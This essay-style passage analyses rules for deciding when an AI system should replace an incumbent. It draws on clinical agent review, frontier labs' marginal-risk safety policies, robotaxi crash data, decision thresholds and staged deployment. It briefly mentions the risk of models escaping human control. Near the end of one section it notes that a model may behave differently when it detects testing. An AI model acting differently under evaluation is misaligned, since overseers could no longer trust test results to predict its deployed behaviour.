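Suppose an agent is right 72% of the time and the clinicians who review its answers are right 90% of the time. If the agent's confidence helps predict which answers are right, the 70% it is most confident in might be 80% accurate. Clinicians could then review only the other 30%, and overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 90% = 83%. If the agent's confidence did not predict accuracy, clinicians would have to review 61% of the answers to reach the same level.

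Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a confidence level for each agent and the other half to test whether a lower confidence bound on the system's reliability reached the target. With a target of 76%, two agents of almost equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Answers needing review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
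| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

An organisation that replaced Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would need about a third more review, which a comparison of the agents alone would not show.

The 76% target is absolute, however, so a system that meets it may still be worse than the incumbent. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If those reviewers currently answer every question that accurately, the qualified system could be 14 percentage points less accurate than the people it replaces. To apply the rule, the organisation would have to base the target on the incumbent's reliability.

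The 90% is also an assumption, because nobody carried out the reviews for the experiment. The answers agents are least sure of may be harder for clinicians too. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. Their framework requires a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of case it handles.

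### Arguing from added risk

When companies that build the most capable AI models decide whether to release one, they often assess its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in a particular year, the company's previous model and a rival's model.

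There is a good case for this approach. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their absolute probability well, but developers can compare what two models can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what cheap and accessible tools already offer. European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to Williams and colleagues, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

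OpenAI made comparisons of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. OpenAI still concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities that someone might misuse.

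For a new downloadable model, rival downloadable models are a more relevant baseline than closed ones, because users of a closed model have to get past the company's safeguards. But if new evidence shows that the downloadable model is dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw the copies and put the incumbent back, even if the model compared favourably before release.

#### When a rival sets the standard

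Some companies also consider rivals' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards must be. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of other publicly available models with weaker security.

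Before relaxing its requirements because of a rival's release, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It would also have to judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

Unlike an incumbent, a rival's model stays in use. Suppose two companies' models each handle 100 million conversations a day. One gives dangerous advice once per million conversations, and the other five times per million.

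| Dangerous answers per day | Careful company | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| If the careful company matches the rival | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The careful company would be no worse than its rival, but total harm would rise by two-thirds. Williams and colleagues make the same point about accidents such as harmful health advice, which become more common as more people use risky models. They also expect the risk of models escaping human control to compound. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance of at least one event would be almost 2%.

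The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival company's model, one company's safeguards may achieve little. But this assumes that the criminal knows about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, and that the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider the last assumption unlikely. The company also has to judge the rival's abilities and safeguards correctly, often without the information it needs.

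Even if each company's judgement is correct, the total risk across an industry can grow a great deal when each accepts a small increase in risk because others are already taking risks. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, but its safeguards could still fall most of the way to that rival's level. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

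#### Baselines that move

A baseline fixed in advance avoids some of this drift. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers only catastrophic outcomes that people cannot bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". That baseline does not become easier to meet when a rival releases a dangerous model. Another part of the framework may still depend on what rivals release. One test for the most serious risk level is whether deploying a model could "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, that test would not be met if a rival's model already enabled the same threat.

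Meta also presumes that minor modifications "inherit the same risk threshold as the underlying model". That saves repeated testing, but many minor modifications could add up to a major one. Meta partly guards against this by requiring a new report when the computing power used grows substantially compared with the total for the last version that had a report. It also requires a new report after significant increases in dangerous capabilities, but does not say which earlier version is the baseline. Under the policy that worked best for Feng and colleagues, Meta would compare each modification with every version already approved.

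The frameworks also change. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions and describes an earlier one that ruled out external release of a high-risk model. The later version, whose wording Meta now uses, permits deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change may be sensible, since safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable, but a release that passes under the new version might have failed under the old one.

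Anthropic also rewrote its policy in February 2026. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that "the risks to society depend on the actions of many developers", and the July version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, the research group behind Williams and colleagues' paper, welcomes the new policy's regular risk reports. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

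### Tasks and actions without precedent

All these comparisons need a baseline. If no person or program now does the new agent's task, the baseline is inaction. Suppose an agent negotiates bills for 1,000 households that never negotiate them. It saves 990 households $200 each and costs the other ten $5,000 each. The average gain is $148, so by that measure the agent beats inaction. But it fails a standard that allows no more households to suffer a large loss than before, because inaction causes no such losses. As with the hospital's rare deaths, someone has to set an absolute limit on losses.

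Developers of frontier models face the same problem when a model has an ability its predecessor lacked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consistent use of criteria for acceptable risk across developers as unsolved. Developers can write a safety case instead, but the methods for writing one are still at an early stage.

Even a familiar task can also involve actions that the old system never took. If the old version of an agent could only draft payments and the new one can send them, the old records contain no payments sent by mistake. Lonkar suggests running such an agent without real effects at first, or requiring a person to approve its actions. A limited release alone gives less protection, because restoring the old version does not bring the money back.

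Many copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 10,000 copies each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, about 100 copies fail on a typical day, and the others may be able to take over their work. If the same unusual event makes them all fail, none fail on 99% of days and all 10,000 fail on the remaining 1%. The average is the same in both cases, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference.

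Shared failures also make a test look larger than it is. A developer who ran 1,000 copies on one ordinary day might record 1,000 successes, but would have learned about only one day. Lonkar warns against treating related cases as independent, as do Chatrath and colleagues. For failures that depend on the day, the developer has to count days instead of copies. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 days without a shared failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen on fewer than 1% of days. The developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

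Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a large, well-designed comparison may not predict what it will do after release.

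## The case for the rule, premise by premise

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the AI has five premises:

1. The incumbent is acceptable.
2. The measure of performance captures what matters.
3. Wrongly approving a candidate is much worse than wrongly refusing one.
4. Developers can get the evidence they need before the system acts.
5. Keeping the incumbent is a safe default.

Therefore, a candidate should take over only after its developers have shown that it does no worse.

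If developers could never get the evidence, the rule would amount to a permanent ban. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, there would be no reason to favour the incumbent when the evidence was evenly balanced.

### An acceptable incumbent

People know how an incumbent tends to fail, and they have usually adapted. Pharmacists learn which prescriptions to query, and engineers put barriers where drivers tend to leave the road. A new system that scores the same on a test may fail in ways nobody has prepared for.

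But people can also get used to serious harm. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, which is sceptical of robotaxis, reports that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 and that these roads are far more dangerous than those in other wealthy countries.

One reply is that a bad incumbent is easy to beat. If the hospital's incumbent succeeded in 50% of cases instead of 61%, the candidate's lead would grow from 8 points to 19, and a trial would need less than a fifth as many patients. The reply works when failures are common, but much less well for events as rare as road deaths. A candidate can also beat a terrible incumbent and still be terrible, so we can rely on the premise only if the incumbent would pass some minimum standard.

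### A measure of what matters

No measure includes everything, but many omissions affect the candidate and the incumbent equally. If a hospital doesn't record nausea and both cause about the same amount of it, the comparison is still fair. Omissions matter when the candidate fails in ways that the incumbent doesn't and the measure leaves out.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that all US cars become autonomous and annual deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman expects the public to object, with good reason, even though far fewer people die. Real robotaxis have blocked fire engines and driven past stopped school buses, and these incidents may not add to the injury count. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only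 Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, make a similar point about passengers, whose ride can go badly wrong without a crash.

Koopman proposes keeping "no worse than human drivers" as one requirement among several. Others include not shifting risk onto any group of road users and not breaking traffic laws without good reason. A car that fails one requirement cannot make up for it by doing very well on another.

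Limits on specific harms cover only the harms somebody has thought to list, and they can let existing harms continue. In the imaginary case, a strict limit on child deaths would leave 40,000 people dying each year until developers fixed the cars. The limit is easier to defend if developers could fix them quickly, as they probably could with cars that run red lights.

### What a 95% threshold implies

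Suppose that approving a good candidate gains G compared with keeping the incumbent, and approving a bad one loses L. If p is the probability that the candidate is good, approving it does better on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (L + G)

If the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a success, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. Raising it to 99% makes sense only if the loss is 99 times the gain.

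In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski gives the same kind of formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient aggressively or wait. If treatment takes one month of good health from a healthy patient and gives an ill patient nine extra months, doctors should treat when the probability of illness is above 10%.

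Success rates alone cannot justify a ratio of 19 in the hospital. Its good candidate gains eight percentage points, so a bad one would have to lose 152, which is impossible. But a bad candidate might also kill patients, or stay in use for a long time. Suppose the hospital could retest a refused candidate after one month but would take 19 months to notice that an approved one was doing harm. If a bad candidate did as much harm each month as a good one did good, the ratio would be 19.

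All this treats 95% as a degree of belief, which a confidence level is not. As in the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the chance that an approved candidate is good depends on how many were good to begin with. For the same test, which approves 5% of bad candidates and 80% of good ones, the cost ratio that justifies approval varies widely:

| Share of candidates that are good | Chance that an approved one is good | Approving pays off if a mistake costs less than |
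|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.8 times a success |
| 50% | 94% | 16 times a success |
| 90% | 99.3% | 144 times a success |

The ratio of 19 is therefore a rough guide, and for this test it is fairly accurate only when about half the candidates are good.

Wrongly refusing a new option is sometimes the worse mistake. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes Manski's hypothetical example, in which cancer patients live for one year on average with the existing treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. Wrongly adopting it shortens patients' lives by eight months and wrongly refusing it shortens them by four years, so the new treatment is worth adopting if the chance that it works is above one in seven.

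A conventional test might have a 5% chance of a false approval and a 20% chance of a false refusal. Patients lose an average of 0.8 years to mistaken refusals if the new treatment is better, but only about 12 days to mistaken approvals if it is worse. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the larger loss to 0.2 years.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the error rate that would minimise the expected harm to patients. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy in their analysis, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

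Regulators may also have the wrong incentives. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece, argues that the FDA takes more blame for approving a bad drug than for rejecting a good one, because newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the people a rejected drug would have saved.

Defenders of testing can reply that users are free to choose another threshold. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) cites Wonnacott's 1986 proposal to set it according to the losses from each kind of error. This is a good answer, but it means giving up 95% as a standard for every deployment. Choosing a threshold also requires a value judgement. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that philosophers have long recognised that planning under uncertainty depends on values as well as knowledge.

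### Evidence before action

Developers can often learn a lot about a system before it makes any decisions. They can test it on old records and in simulators, or have it make recommendations that nobody follows and compare them with what people did.

This may not be enough for harms as rare as road deaths, given the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated. Kalra admitted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update could make earlier driving experience irrelevant.

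Developers can get around this by starting with a small fleet or a human supervisor. IIHS studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher.

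Nobody could have collected this evidence without first letting the cars drive. For rare harms, then, the premise is true only if "before the system acts" means before it acts on a large scale. Officials have to approve the first small deployment based on weaker evidence and a judgement that the possible harm is tolerable.

### The cost of waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compared two policies for self-driving cars. One would allow the cars onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions studied, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

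RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, the cars launched in 2020 become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. These results depend heavily on the user's assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users specify how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, neither of which the model predicts. Users also supply other assumptions, such as the growth in traffic and the future safety of ordinary cars.

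The most important assumption is that self-driving cars need widespread use to improve quickly. If they don't, waiting might cause few or no extra deaths. RAND considered rapid improvement before widespread use implausible, but Waymo's record now casts doubt on that judgement. Waymo has roughly 3,000 cars in a country with 285 million registered vehicles, and it already reports 82% fewer injury crashes. That reduction is within the range RAND described as nearly perfect, although RAND was modelling deaths, not injury crashes.

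Early deployment could also backfire. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and suggested a standard between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and said that neither the spouse nor the companies involved had influenced the research.

The study is mainly an argument against demanding near-perfection, and the incumbent rule doesn't demand that. A car that is 10% safer than people easily meets the standard of being no worse, but this is hard to prove. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, such a car would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it causes fewer deaths. That is nearly 190 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. If the proof had to cover deaths, the rule would in practice exclude the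 cars that RAND wanted to admit.

### The reversal test

People may also favour the incumbent simply because it is already in place. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

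The *reversal test* is a way to detect this bias. We ask someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is best. For example, a doctor who objects to giving treatment B to more than 10% of patients should say whether 5% would be better. If not, the doctor needs a reason for thinking 10% is about right.

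Bostrom and Ord accept several possible reasons, including the cost of switching. Risk can be another, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because an untested change could turn out much better than expected as well as much worse. They add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. It is therefore a stronger argument against refusing to try 15% than against refusing to jump to 90%.

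Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The test works better for quantities, such as a dose or a percentage, than for a choice between two unrelated programs. Preferring an incumbent for its longer record is not bias if the record contains relevant evidence. The test is most useful when people would demand proof from whichever system happened to arrive second.

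### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Irreversibility is a better reason for caution than familiarity. Suppose a new system is equally likely to gain 10 units a year or lose 6, and the organisation will learn which after one year.

| Choice | Average total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 20 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if it is good | 45 |
| Adopt now and withdraw after a year if it is bad | 47 |

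The system's annual gains and losses are the same in every row. Waiting is worth more when adoption is permanent, because it keeps both options open, but an organisation that can withdraw does slightly better by starting at once.

Waiting has this value only if it brings information. If the organisation could learn nothing without adopting the system, waiting a year and then adopting permanently would yield an average of 18, less than the 20 from adopting now. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since a better system next year cannot help someone who dies this year.

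Another defence of the default is that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it. In Koopman's imaginary case, the autonomous cars cause 10,000 deaths and prevent 40,000. Someone who thought causing a death was more than four times as bad as allowing one would reject the cars. Bostrom and Ord describe *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer a greater harm from inaction to a lesser harm from action, but they accept that their tests do not settle whether causing and allowing harm differ morally.

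Even if causing harm is worse than allowing it, the difference doesn't always favour the incumbent. A hospital that keeps its old policy still prescribes treatments and causes their side effects. A government that bans a safer car actively stops people from using it. The distinction matters more when a new system exposes people to a danger they did not choose and would not otherwise face, for example when robotaxis start running on a street that pedestrians use.

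### Four alternatives for one city

A city is deciding whether to replace its taxi drivers with a driverless fleet. The human drivers injure 1,000 people a year. Based on tests so far, officials think there is a 70% chance that the fleet would injure 600 a year and a 30% chance that it would injure 1,400. Either five more years of testing off the road or one year of driving in the city would show which is true.

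Officials who act on *expected value* choose the option with the best average result. The fleet's average is 840 injuries, so they would approve it. Under an *absolute safety floor*, here a limit of 500 injuries a year, they would refuse it. Under *graduated permission*, they would give the fleet 5% of journeys for a year, then either all journeys or none. Under the incumbent rule, they would keep the human drivers during the five years of testing.

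| Rule | Injuries avoided over ten years, on average | Extra injuries if the fleet is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, permanent launch | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Expected value, full launch with withdrawal after a year | 2,680 | 400 |
| Graduated permission | 2,528 | 20 |
| Incumbent rule, with testing off the road | 1,400 | 0 |
| Absolute floor | 0 | 0 |

Graduated permission reduces the possible harm by 95% but gives up about 6% of the average benefit of a full launch with withdrawal. It can also supply the proof that the incumbent rule requires. Human drivers would injure about 50 people on 5% of the journeys. If the fleet injured 38 or fewer on the same share, that would show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet that would cause 600 injuries a year in a full launch would pass this test more than nine times out of ten.

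The city could then combine the incumbent rule with a floor. Suppose human taxi drivers injure 200 pedestrians a year, and officials also require proof that the fleet would injure no more than 250. To pass, the fleet could injure at most six pedestrians in the trial year. A fleet exactly as safe for pedestrians as the human drivers would average ten and fail 87% of the time, so the city might have to extend the trial. But without the floor, a fleet could pass by protecting its passengers while injuring more pedestrians.

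Deciding by expected value works best for frequent, minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as choosing playlists or advertisements. Requiring 95% confidence for each one would block many improvements to prevent small losses.

Graduated permission suits actions whose failures appear quickly and stay contained, as with robotaxis and many customer service tasks. Kalra compares early self-driving cars to new human drivers, who need time on the road to improve. But Koopman points out that young drivers are a small share of all drivers and most mature, while a fleet that drove like an 18-year-old could make up most of a city's traffic. Permission should therefore expand only as results improve, which requires good monitoring. IIHS says the current US data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they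 drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

An absolute floor is most useful when there is no incumbent, or when the incumbent is too dangerous to serve as a standard. It can also limit catastrophic harm regardless of the average benefit. But if refusing the candidate would not end the existing danger, a floor that neither system meets may leave people with the worse system.

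The incumbent rule combined with a floor is best for serious, hard-to-reverse decisions where the incumbent is tolerable and developers can get enough evidence. Choosing drug doses in intensive care is one example. The hospital can test the AI system's advice while doctors remain in charge, but it cannot undo a fatal dose by restoring the old software.
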